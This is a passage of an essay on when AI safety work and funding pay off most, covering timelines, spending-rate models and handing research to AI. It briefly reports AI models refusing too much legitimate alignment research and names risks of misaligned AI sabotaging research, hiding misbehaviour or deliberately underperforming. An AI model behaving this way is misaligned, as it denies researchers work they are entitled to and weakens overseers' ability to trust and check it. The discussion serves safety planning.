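Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* quantifies the argument about leverage. It takes the rough distribution of when important decisions will happen, which Greenblatt endorsed, and multiplies each period's share by the leverage of work done in that period.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
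| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The essay applies this to a student considering a two-year master's degree from January 2027, which would make the student 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. The degree scores slightly higher than starting work at once without the leverage weights, 63 to 60, but starting work scores higher when they are included, 87 to 61.

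The evidence for the multipliers is weak. They are adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety, and Multiplier says they may be totally wrong. However, starting work is better than doing the degree if effort before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of effort in the following years, which is much less than a factor of 3.

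The low weight on the years after 2036 is more debatable. If those years had the same leverage as 2029 to 2036, their share would be 31% instead of 13%, and the share before 2029 would fall to 35%. Someone working to improve the future after AI arrives might well prefer those figures. The multipliers also account for how neglected each period is, so the table shows where one more person would be most useful. The whole field should not split its effort in these proportions, because the early period would become less neglected as more people worked on it.

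In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney lists considerations on both sides without quantifying them. Besides neglect and predictability, he counts flexibility as a reason to plan for an early deadline, since people who have prepared for one can usually change plans if it doesn't come. As reasons to plan for a late deadline, he mentions that many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and that a future American government may be more open to regulating AI than the present one.

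Delaney concludes that the field should perhaps plan for the 30th percentile of its timelines, the date by which there is a 30% chance that the deadline has arrived. That is early 2029 on Greenblatt's March forecast and early 2033 on Ord's. Delaney calls this very simplistic and thinks people should specialise, with company staff planning for very early dates and secondary-school students for later ones. Specialising seems better than everyone planning for the same percentile, because a field that planned only for 2033 would have nothing ready in 2029.

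### Probabilities, leverage and values

The next table shows each source of disagreement separately, assuming logarithmic returns and no carry-over. It counts deadlines before March 2031 as early and treats Ord's and Greenblatt's milestones as if they were the same.

| Assumption about leverage | Early share on Ord's probability (20%) | Early share on Greenblatt's probability (50%) |
|---|---|---|
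| Equal in both periods | 20% | 50% |
| Twice as high if the deadline is early | 33% | 67% |
| Twice as high, but the future is worth 1.5 times as much if the deadline is late | 25% | 57% |

Most of the gap between Ord and Greenblatt comes from the probabilities they assign. In every row, the early share differs by at least 30 percentage points between their two forecasts. News can change this part of the disagreement quickly. Someone who accepted the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues would choose a higher early share than either column shows, even if their view of leverage had not changed since March.

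On takeover work, Greenblatt and Forethought disagree mostly about leverage, because the note makes no claim about which date is most likely. Both favour early deadlines for experienced people who can start now, and they differ mainly over money and people who still need training. Ord and Greenblatt also disagree partly about leverage, since a few slow projects with very large benefits would justify more late-deadline work under either of their forecasts.

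Values matter most in choosing between preventing takeover and improving the future in other ways. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%, Forethought's formula and the 2027 figures imply that raising the value of the future by one percentage point is worth four times as much as cutting takeover risk by one point on Taylor's estimate, and 18 times as much on MacAskill's. The ratios are high because Taylor and MacAskill both think that even a future without takeover would probably fall far short of the best one.

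Someone who thinks almost any future under human control would be nearly as good as the best one would set K_b close to 1 for every date. They would ignore the 30 to 50% adjustment and see little left to improve once people had avoided a takeover. Greenblatt considers work on better futures the most persuasive counterargument to his view, but he doubts that it should take up a large share of effort or that late deadlines give it more leverage. The first doubt depends largely on values, so a better forecast of the deadline would not resolve it.

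## Spreading people and money over the years

Funders and researchers have to decide when to make their effort, as well as how much effort each possible deadline deserves. A foundation can spend its money this year, or invest it and spend more later. Researchers cannot save their working hours, but they can use this year to train or recruit people who will do more research in later years.

### When a year of work is worth most

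In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord described one effect that favours later work and four that favour earlier work.

Nearsightedness is the effect that favours waiting. The further away a danger is, the less anyone knows about its form or how to prevent it. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learns that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. The transformer, which appeared three years after Ord's essay, is a real example of something earlier researchers did not know about.

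The other effects make early work more valuable:

- **Course setting** means finding and correcting a wrong direction. If a community is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, it wastes more careers the longer it takes to notice.
- **Self-improvement** means gaining a lasting ability. A degree at the start of a career leaves more years in which to use it.
- **Growth** means work that increases the amount of later work, such as investing or recruiting. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well lead to a hundred later hours, although growth slows once the most interested people have joined.
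- **Serial depth** limits how much extra people can speed up the work later. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

Ord concluded that people should mostly start with course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave research on specific risks until later. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later, while work on growth was ten times as valuable if done early. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was real or win the field academic credibility.

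This advice relied on surveys that gave median dates of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI, then 25 to 35 years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, 12 years away. With less time left, nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait, and recruits have fewer years to contribute.

Suppose a mentor can spend a year either doing a research project that is ready by the end of it, or training people who will finish one equally valuable project in each of years three, four and five. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

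| Hazard per year | Research this year | Training this year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 (Ord) | 0.96 | 2.51 |
| 0.139 (Greenblatt) | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The two choices are equally good at a hazard of about 0.38. Both March forecasts are well below that, so training is better under either. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues is above it until the end of 2027, and someone who accepts that forecast should train others only if the training produces results within months.

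### Starting early because steps must follow one another

Serial depth matters most when a funder expects to have more money later. Suppose a line of research needs six team-years of work, and the funder can afford either one team now or six teams two years from now.

If the teams can divide the work cleanly, the funder should wait. Six teams that start in two years will finish a year later, and at Greenblatt's hazard they have a 66% chance of finishing in time. One team that starts now needs six years and has a 43% chance. But if the work is six one-year steps that each need the result of the one before, the five extra teams don't help, and waiting lowers the chance from 43% to 33%.

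A funder with little money should therefore start with the work that has the most steps that must be done in order, even with a very small team, and postpone work that many people can later do in parallel. But a long chain of research also suffers most from nearsightedness, because a wrong guess at the first step can make all the later steps irrelevant. Ord was less certain of serial depth than of the other effects. The business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most, and he did not know how early a deep research programme would have to start.

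### How an uncertain date favours research now

Ord's advice to build capacity first suits a deadline known to be decades away. Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that the chance of an early deadline strengthens the case for doing direct research now, because work for an early deadline is more neglected.

Cotton-Barratt compared extra work on AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with extra work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now ("later"). The inputs were median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the first model, extra work does not change how much work other people do. The value of soon work relative to later work is then the product of three ratios:

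- how likely AI is to arrive soon rather than later: 0.22
- how relevant today's work would be in each case: 1.5
- how much more work the later problem will receive in total: 10

The product is 3.3, so work on the sooner problem is about three times as valuable as work on the later one. In the second model, work attracts more work, so adding 1% to the total work done on a problem keeps that total 1% higher from then on. The comparison therefore depends on how much work each problem has already received. The researchers guessed that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on it about 1.5 times as valuable.

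Ord's March forecast implies about a 57% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and a 26% chance in the 50 years after that. The ratio of these two probabilities has therefore risen from 0.22 in 2015 to 2.2. If nothing else had changed, both models would now favour work on the soon problem. But most of the recent safety research has been on current AI systems. If the soon problem has by now received more than 2.2 times as much work as the later one, the second model still favours work on the later one.

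### A model of how fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates the share of capital a funder should spend each year. In the model, one funder controls all the money for reducing risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divides spending between research and influence. Influence means some control over how developers build AI, through personal contacts or law.

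With their main inputs, the model works as follows:

1. **Money**, M, grows at a rate r and falls with spending on research (x_R) and influence (x_I): dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I. The growth rate starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%.
2. **Research**, R, follows dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R. The second term is there because old research slowly loses its relevance.
3. **Influence**, I, follows dI/dt = c(t) × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I. Existing influence makes more of it easier to gain, but half of it disappears in under three years. The factor c(t) falls over time as others compete for the same influence.
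4. **Preparedness**, Z, combines the two: Z = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ). The weight γ sets the importance of research, and ρ sets how easily research can replace influence.
5. **The chance of success** if AGI arrives at time t is an S-shaped function of preparedness: Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(Z − Z₀))). Z₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance, and l sets how steep the curve is.
6. **The result** is the average of Q over the funder's timelines, p(t), with a 2% discount rate for other disasters: U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−0.02t) dt.

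A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest U.

The exponent of 0.3 in the second step gives the funder a strong reason to spread spending out, because doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research that year. Ignoring interest and lost relevance, a budget spread over four years buys 2.6 times as much research as the same budget spent in one. The exponent roughly represents serial depth, since it makes a late rush inefficient.

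The next table shows the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030 as a share of capital per year. The difficulty levels differ in how steep the S-curve is and in the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. Two entries are ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places for the hard case.

| Difficulty (chance of success in 2022) | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
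|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Funders in 2022 were spending at most about 3% a year, below every figure in the table. The best schedule generally raised U by 5 to 15% compared with spending only the investment returns, and the gain was largest when the deadline was near and the problem hard. These gains are relative to U's starting value. When Cook and Corlouer varied the starting money, U was 0.32 with the full budget, so a 10% gain would be about three percentage points.

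### Why a hard problem can justify saving

When AGI is near, the best spending rate rises with the difficulty of the problem, but when AGI is far off, the best rate is lowest for the hard problem. Much of this is due to the S-shaped success curve, on which extra preparedness helps far more when the chance of success is around 50% than when it is near zero or 100%.

Suppose a funder has $2 billion, which will double if invested. The deadline is equally likely to come before or after the money doubles, and every billion spent triples the odds of success. The table shows the average chance of success.

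| Chance of success with no spending | Spend $2 billion now | Save, then spend $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 23% |
| 20% | 69% | 58% |

In the first row, $2 billion leaves the funder on the flat part of the curve whether the deadline is early or late. Saving leaves almost no chance of success if the deadline is early but raises the chance to 45% if it is late, so the funder should save unless the early deadline is more than 83% likely. In the second row, $2 billion already reaches the upper part of the curve, so the funder should save only if the early deadline is less than about 35% likely.

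Cook and Corlouer found that when AGI is likely to come soon, the best schedule only occasionally involves saving. In their example of such a case, the chance of success in 2022 is 0.1%, the discount rate is very low, and research can largely replace influence. The funder must also expect to reach the steep part of the curve within a few decades. For the same reason, a funder with a tenth of the 2022 budget should save to reach the steep part later, while one with ten times the budget should spend a much larger share each year.

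A funder who expects AGI around 2050 should still spend heavily now if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is quickly becoming more expensive.

### Holding money for a late warning

A funder might also keep a reserve to spend once the deadline is clearly close. Cook and Corlouer model this as a "fire alarm" that reveals exactly when AGI will arrive. With six months' warning, in which the funder spends 10% of its money, U is 36% higher than with no warning. With a year's warning, in which the funder spends 20%, U is 56% higher than with no warning.

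The prospect of a warning also raises the best rate of spending beforehand, which they had not expected. This is probably in part because earlier work makes spending after the warning more productive. With their inputs, doubling the research that exists when the warning comes increases the research the funder can add afterwards by 23%.

However, the 36% and 56% figures are unreliable. Philip Trammell, an economist who studies the timing of philanthropy, noticed that the relative value of spending before and after the warning depends on the units of money, because the model raises research spending to the power 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it. Writing the same budget in dollars instead of millions of dollars multiplies the pre-warning term by 63 and the post-warning term by only 2. Cook replied that the main spending rates assume no warning, so this error does not affect them.

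If the exponent is really this low, a reserve a tenth the size would buy almost 90% as much late research. Cook and Corlouer chose a low exponent because they expected only a few people, perhaps inside the leading company, to have the access needed for useful work. A small reserve with a prepared plan and people who already have that access therefore seems better than a large one without them.

A real warning would also be much less clear than the one in the model, as the disagreement over METR's November report showed. A funder who waited for certainty might not spend the reserve in time.

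### What better timelines would be worth

The best spending rate depends heavily on timelines, so a funder might want to improve its forecast before choosing a rate. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the same model to estimate the benefit of a better forecast, comparing forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039.

A funder who moves from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one, and changes its spending to match, raises U by about 40%. Moving the other way raises U by 20%. A change of less than 10 percentage points in the funder's confidence raises U by almost nothing, and even moving from 40% to 60% confidence in one forecast raises it very little.

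The follow-up's details are inconsistent. Its worked example gives 35% instead of 40%, and according to its analysis, people who are wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain, which contradicts the 40% and 20% figures. The finding about small changes is more useful. A funder has little reason to rewrite its budget after every quarterly forecast, unless it is nearly certain of a date that may be badly wrong.

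### Objections to the model

Trammell thought the model was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but he thought its mistakes made the numbers unreliable. He also objected that when several funders respond to each other, the best schedule for a sole funder may not be the best for any of them.

Trammell had already studied such a game in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021). In its simplest settings, patient funders spend nothing early, and impatient funders spend everything at once because they know the patient ones will pay for later work. Cook answered that AI safety funders have similar enough goals that treating them as one large funder is a reasonable approximation.

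The inputs are a more obvious weakness. The model has about 40 of them, and Cook reports spending "at least five minutes" on each, sometimes only five. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest flaw is its poor treatment of research that others fund, particularly if the deadline is late. The model also ignores any effect of spending on when AGI arrives, and the computer may not always find the best schedule.

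In November 2022 Cook added a simulation that varied nearly all the inputs at random. The best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. These figures come from few simulation runs, but they are a better guide for a funder unsure of its inputs than the 35% at the top of the range. They are still higher than the actual spending rate in 2022.

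*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used an earlier model and also found that shorter timelines call for faster spending, but the best rate never rose above 5% a year, even with a median AGI date only ten years away. One reason is that the model assumes the funder also values money left over after AGI arrives. Spending was much faster in an earlier draft without that assumption. A funder choosing between 5% and 35% should therefore first decide whether it wants any money left after the deadline.

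### What has changed since 2022

The amount of money has changed most. Cook and Corlouer assumed $4 billion for AI safety, about an eighth of the $32.3 billion they counted in the effective altruism community. More than half of that total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. An eighth of the rest would have been about $1.9 billion. In the model, a funder with less money should spend it more slowly.

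Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 has the opposite effect, and a far larger one. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts at about $144 billion, based on the share price on 23 November. If an eighth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $18 billion, more than four times the 2022 assumption. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), but these promises are not legally binding.

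Little of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, the founders may have to wait until November, and the charitable fund has announced no timetable. In the model, by contrast, all of a funder's money is ready to spend.

The delay gives donors who already have cash a reason to give sooner, because their money will be a smaller share of the total once the new donors arrive. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists about $570 million in AI safety giving by the main funders in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected in 2026, with some double counting. If all of it paid for research, then with the model's exponent of 0.3, an extra dollar would buy 2.3 times as much research in 2025 as in 2026. A donor who waited until 2026 would need a return of about 130% to do as well.

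More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* argues that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. It also identifies staff time as the main limit on Coefficient Giving's growth. A funder limited by staff time may not be able to reach the model's best spending rate quickly.

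The case for gaining influence early has probably become stronger too. *we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay by someone who works on AI safety policy, argues that political opportunities are closing before the 2028 election and that new organisations need years to earn trust. The model already assumes that influence will become more expensive. It also assumes that influence fades within a few years, but this matters less if the deadline is near.

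Shorter timelines also favour faster spending. Cook's early forecast, with a median of 2027, was an extreme case in 2022 but is now close to the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues. Someone who accepts that forecast should consider the spending rates in the left-hand column of the spending table, or even higher ones, unless success is so unlikely that no affordable amount of spending before the deadline would help.

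The main new reason to save is that AI investments could bring very high returns. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Davidson suggest that such investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold. They argue that donors should spend most of their money during the period when AI rapidly improves itself, partly because the money could then buy AI labour. The 2022 model tested only much lower returns, from 5 to 20% a year. Within that range, faster growth raised the best spending rate, perhaps because a funder who will be rich anyway gains less by saving.

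In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested giving about 5% of a large donor's budget before the end of 2029, and recommends 30 to 50% instead. Ignoring investment growth, the draft's figure works out to about 1.5% a year and Carol N's to 10 to 18%. Carol N's main objection is that future donors hold the same kinds of shares as the large donor. If a donor who provides half of this year's funding waited for $1 billion to become $10 billion, other donors' wealth could also grow tenfold, leaving the $10 billion as about 1% of the total.

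This objection is strong if those donors will fund the same work, but weaker for projects they are likely to avoid. For example, Anthropic's staff may be reluctant to fund campaigns against AI companies, so a donor who cares about such campaigns has less reason to fear that new money will crowd them out. That donor still has to consider whether the campaigns would come too late.

Whether the field now spends too slowly depends on how much of the new wealth one counts. Annual giving of $1.85 billion is 46% of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed, a faster rate than any in their table. But it is only about 10% of the $18 billion that might come from Anthropic's fund and employees, which is too slow if the deadline is near. Donors with cash can help close that gap while the shareholders wait to sell, especially by funding serial research and organisations that need time to grow.

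## Leaving work for AI researchers to do later

Donors who save money for the period of fastest AI progress do so partly in the hope of buying AI labour. Researchers face a similar choice about their projects. If AI will soon be able to complete a project in weeks that would take a team years, the team could work on something else in the meantime, or start the project and leave AI to finish it. The better plan depends on how long before the deadline capable AI researchers arrive, and on which parts of the research AI speeds up.

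### When a project can wait

*Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* sets out the simplest case. A project can wait if

(date a better research tool arrives) + (time the project takes with it) < (date someone will use the results).

The essay gives the example of a five-year study of how best to exploit the natural resources of Uranus. Nobody can use the answer until spacecraft can get there, so starting today gains nothing if a tool that speeds up the study arrives long before then. A commenter adds that other people are also more likely to do a project once it becomes easy, so whoever starts early may contribute less than they think.

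Delaying a project does not usually make it finish sooner. Suppose that each year AI halves the time research takes. A team that begins a five-year project today and adopts each improvement as it comes will finish in 2.2 years. Only a team that had to keep the tools it started with would gain by waiting, and it would do best to start in 1.8 years and finish 3.2 years from today. Most teams can change their tools, so the main reason to postpone a project is to do other work first.

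Safety research also has an uncertain deadline instead of a known date of use. Suppose a project would take a team five years, the deadline has Greenblatt's hazard of 0.139 a year, and AI arrives in two years and works ten times as fast as the team. If the team postpones the project until then, it finishes after 2.5 years and has a 71% chance of being in time. If the team starts now, AI has only three years of work left to do when it arrives, and the chance is 73%, so two years of human work add two percentage points. If the AI never arrives, the chance is 50% if the team starts now and 38% if it waits two years.

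However, AI that speeds up safety research will probably speed up other AI research too, bringing the deadline closer. Suppose the hazard jumps to 2 a year when the AI arrives, which leaves six months on average. The AI would have a 37% chance of finishing the whole project in time, and a 55% chance if people had already done two of its five years of work. A head start is therefore worth much more if the fast period is short.

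### Ten small projects or one large one

Suppose a team can do ten small projects in the next six months, and that by then AI agents will be good enough to help it do a large project in two months. The team can finish all eleven projects in eight months. If it did the large project first, by hand, it would have only one result after seven months.

This makes postponing look better than it is, because a team that started with the large project could use the same agents from month six. It would have one month's work left on that project, which the agents would cut to about nine days. If the agents sped up the small projects by the same factor, this team would also finish everything by month eight. Postponing the large project saves time only if AI speeds it up more than it speeds up the small ones. The team should therefore start with the project AI will help with least, whether it is large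 or small.

The next table assumes that AI helps only with the large project.

| AI help arrives | Deadline | Finished if large project goes first | Finished if small projects go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | End of month 7 | Large project, 1 small | 10 small |
| Month 6 | End of month 8 | Large project, 2 small | Large project, 10 small |
| Too late | Middle of month 7 | Nothing | 10 small |
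| Too late | End of month 10 | Large project, 5 small | 10 small |

If the AI is late, the team that postponed the large project needs until month 13 to finish it by hand, so it loses the large result if the deadline falls between months 7 and 13. But if the deadline falls early in month 7, the small projects are the better choice whether or not the AI arrives, because the large one would still be unfinished.

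At Greenblatt's hazard rate and with no AI help, a team should do the small projects first unless the large one is worth more than about 12 of them. If AI help is certain to arrive in month six, the threshold rises to 37. If the help may instead never come, a team whose large project is worth 20 small ones should postpone it only if the help has at least a 61% chance of arriving in month six.

### Starting work that people cannot finish

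In April 2025 Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even the slowest research is worth starting, because a hopelessly incomplete agenda can still be useful as a prompt for a future AI that does research. People can direct such an AI more easily towards a line of research that they already understand. If nobody has developed any such lines, people will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

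Nesov thinks this argument applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, and less to interpretability and methods of controlling untrusted AI, which could be useful soon anyway. The argument can work even if the deadline is early, as long as people leave unfinished research in a form that AI researchers can continue, and the AI researchers then have enough time to finish it.

How much this helps depends on the share of its value that unfinished work keeps. The next table again compares five one-year tests, each worth 1, with one five-year project. It shows how much the long project must be worth to match the tests if full automation of AI research interrupts it and AI takes over the project. For instance, a project that is 40% complete passes on 40% of its value multiplied by the share in the first column.

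| Share of value that survives the hand-off | Greenblatt's March forecast | Hazard of 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 17.2 |
| A tenth | 6.6 | 12.8 |
| Half | 5.6 | 6.3 |

Leaving work for AI researchers to do later hardly changes the case for deep work if the deadline is fairly distant. When the deadline is near, it could make deep work almost three times as easy to justify, but only if half of the work's value survives the hand-off. Most of the replies to Nesov gave reasons to expect that less would survive.

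#### Whether anyone picks it up

Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that human effort on an agenda is wasted if the AI researchers do not pursue it, and they probably will not if the leaders of their AI company do not respect it. Researchers who plan for a hand-off should therefore make their work credible to those leaders. Jurkovic also advised them to prepare to supervise large numbers of AI agents and to delay projects that are mostly engineering.

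John Wentworth replied that company leaders would matter little. He argued that no company keeps a large lead for long, and that as long as one of them sells access to a model close to the best, researchers elsewhere can use it for whatever they like. In his view, the important preparation is learning to use AI researchers well. Lucas Teixeira doubted that this would be enough, because companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research, and safety work has to keep pace with that research. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their strongest models, for example because they were too useful for cyberattacks.

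So far, Wentworth has mostly been right about access. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) could run 20 models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5, on the kind of research tasks that AI companies do. But Opus 5.5 and another Anthropic model refused one of the eight tasks. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's models refuse too much alignment research.

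Teixeira's objection seems stronger if AI progress accelerates. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, a company that releases its models 90 days late keeps a lead equal to six months of progress at the old pace. It is therefore safer to leave outsiders to continue an agenda that needs little computing power, such as most theory, than one that needs large experiments.

#### How much value is lost

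Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, agreed that half a paper on decision theory is better than nothing but guessed that short timelines make such research ten times less useful. Time spent on it also can't be spent on monitoring current systems or on policy.

It is easy to lose that much. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone continues the agenda, a 50% chance that the AI doing so is trustworthy, and 40% of the value survives if both go well. The expected share that survives is then 10%. These numbers are invented, but splitting the estimate into three factors can help identify improvements. Making the work easy to continue could double the 40% figure, whereas another year of results might not change any of the three.

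A flawed agenda could also do harm by entrenching bad ideas, and Charbel-Raphaël thought it might be better to leave AI less but better guidance, perhaps on methods and ways to verify results. This is a good argument against handing over a single favoured theory, but a weaker one against handing over several rival theories with the known objections to each and a record of what failed, since an AI researcher could then see which parts people doubted.

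#### Whether the AI can be trusted

The most basic objection, from a commenter called Haiku, was that the AI doing the research would itself be misaligned. Haiku also argued that safety research almost certainly could not outpace AI development even from an equal start, and that it was already far behind. Kabir Kumar similarly accused Nesov of assuming that an AI able to help with deep alignment research would have few goals of its own.

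Nesov's essay does not answer the concern that a misaligned AI could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas, and a better-written agenda would not stop it from doing so. People can reduce the danger by using untrusted AI only where they can check the result thoroughly. They should also keep some work to themselves. For example, they should not let a model that might be deceptive design the hidden tests meant to catch deceptive models.

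### How good AI is at research

Postponing a project also requires guessing what AI will be able to do. In *TasteVal*, an AI decided which experiments to run on a machine-learning problem and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI wrote all the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job and compared each model with the best expert on each of eight tasks.

By October 2026, the experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results had doubled only about every 15 months over the whole period.

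The tasks also had clear scores and fast feedback, which Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge may make AI look better than it is at research in general. Three other tests from 2026 give a less favourable picture:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The estimate for other researchers was 77%.
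- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly fail to choose better questions.
- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

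Agreement with other researchers is an imperfect measure, since an unusual proposal may be the best one. The *TASTE* result is also uncertain by about ten percentage points for each model. But together the tests suggest that AI is much better at pursuing a well-defined question than at choosing one, so a team that chooses the question before handing it over is using AI for what it does better.

Reports differ on how much AI speeds up real research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR estimated that the pace of improvement in Anthropic's AI capabilities had only doubled, so most of the extra code seems not to have led to extra progress.

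In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview at the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report is the better evidence because it relied on an internal index, which had risen at a steady rate, though things may have changed since.

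A planner should not assume that a tenfold speed-up has already arrived or will arrive by a particular date. Evidence that AI is getting better at research strengthens the case for leaving work to it, but also suggests that the deadline is sooner. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model as a rough illustration, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

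### Why safety research is hard to check

AI can improve fastest at work that people or computers can check easily, and some kinds of research are much easier to check than others. In some, the goal is to improve a number, such as the computing power needed to train a model. Others make predictions that an experiment can test, or claims that a proof can settle. People can judge the rest only by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment can show whether a definition of deception captures what matters or whether a list of dangers is complete.

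All three kinds occur in safety research, but capabilities research has more of the first, which is the main reason to expect AI to speed up capabilities research before safety research. Companies also have stronger commercial reasons to automate capabilities research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model that hides its misbehaviour makes it harder to tell whether safety is improving. Capabilities researchers seldom have to worry that a model is deliberately underperforming.

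There are also reasons to expect the opposite order. Much safety research needs less computing power, so extra AI researchers would spend less time waiting for machines. As models become able to work for weeks, measuring their abilities may take weeks too, whereas many safety experiments can use tasks that last minutes. These advantages help little in areas where nobody can tell a good result from a bad one.

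Within safety, the work closest to engineering will probably speed up first. That includes tests for dangerous capabilities and methods of controlling untrusted models, because researchers can plant an attack and see whether a monitor catches it. Theory will probably be last. Africa's forecast from March 2026 has the same order:

| Kind of work | Example | Expected automation |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a clear specification | Running a set of tests on a new model | Nearly complete within 6 to 12 months |
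| Open-ended technical work | Designing a test for a new kind of misbehaviour | Possible for much experimental work by mid-2027 |
| Making a vague concern precise | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | About twice as fast, with no larger change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding which dangers the field should study | Last |

Africa thinks most agendas are stuck on the third kind. Of five agendas Africa reviewed, three had explicitly not found the right precise questions.

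Even experts find such work hard to judge. Before they discussed the proposals in *TASTE*, researchers agreed only about 53% of the time. Discussing the proposals and removing less confident answers raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only pairs with clearly different scores raised it to 77%. An AI trained on individual researchers' first impressions would learn from a very noisy signal.

Omissions are a further difficulty. A person can usually confirm a flaw that an AI points out in a safety argument, but if the AI says there are no more flaws, the person has to trust it or repeat the search. Africa reports Joe Carlsmith's view that people could check a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, through independent lines of evidence. This would help if each line were simple enough to follow, but it might fail for a superintelligent system if the argument for its safety were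 beyond human understanding.

### Is deep mathematics still slow?

Africa expected well-defined mathematical work to lag behind experimental machine learning by roughly 6 to 12 months. By autumn 2026 that gap had largely closed. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A computer-checkable version of the proof followed the next day, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

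Checking old proofs has become fast too. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by humans, produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

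Proving a precise statement is therefore no longer a good example of research that needs decades of human work. But in all three cases mathematicians had already agreed on the statement, and agent foundations has few such statements. Its researchers are still trying to work out what it means for one system to be aligned with another. Checking by computer that a theorem follows from a definition doesn't show that the definition is the right one.

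The change could still make theory much more attractive. Suppose a five-year theoretical project needs two years to find the right definitions and three to prove things about them. If AI makes the first part twice as fast, as Africa expected, and the second part ten times as fast, the project takes 1.3 years. Its chance of finishing in time rises from 50% to 83% at Greenblatt's hazard, and from 8% to 52% at a hazard of 0.5.

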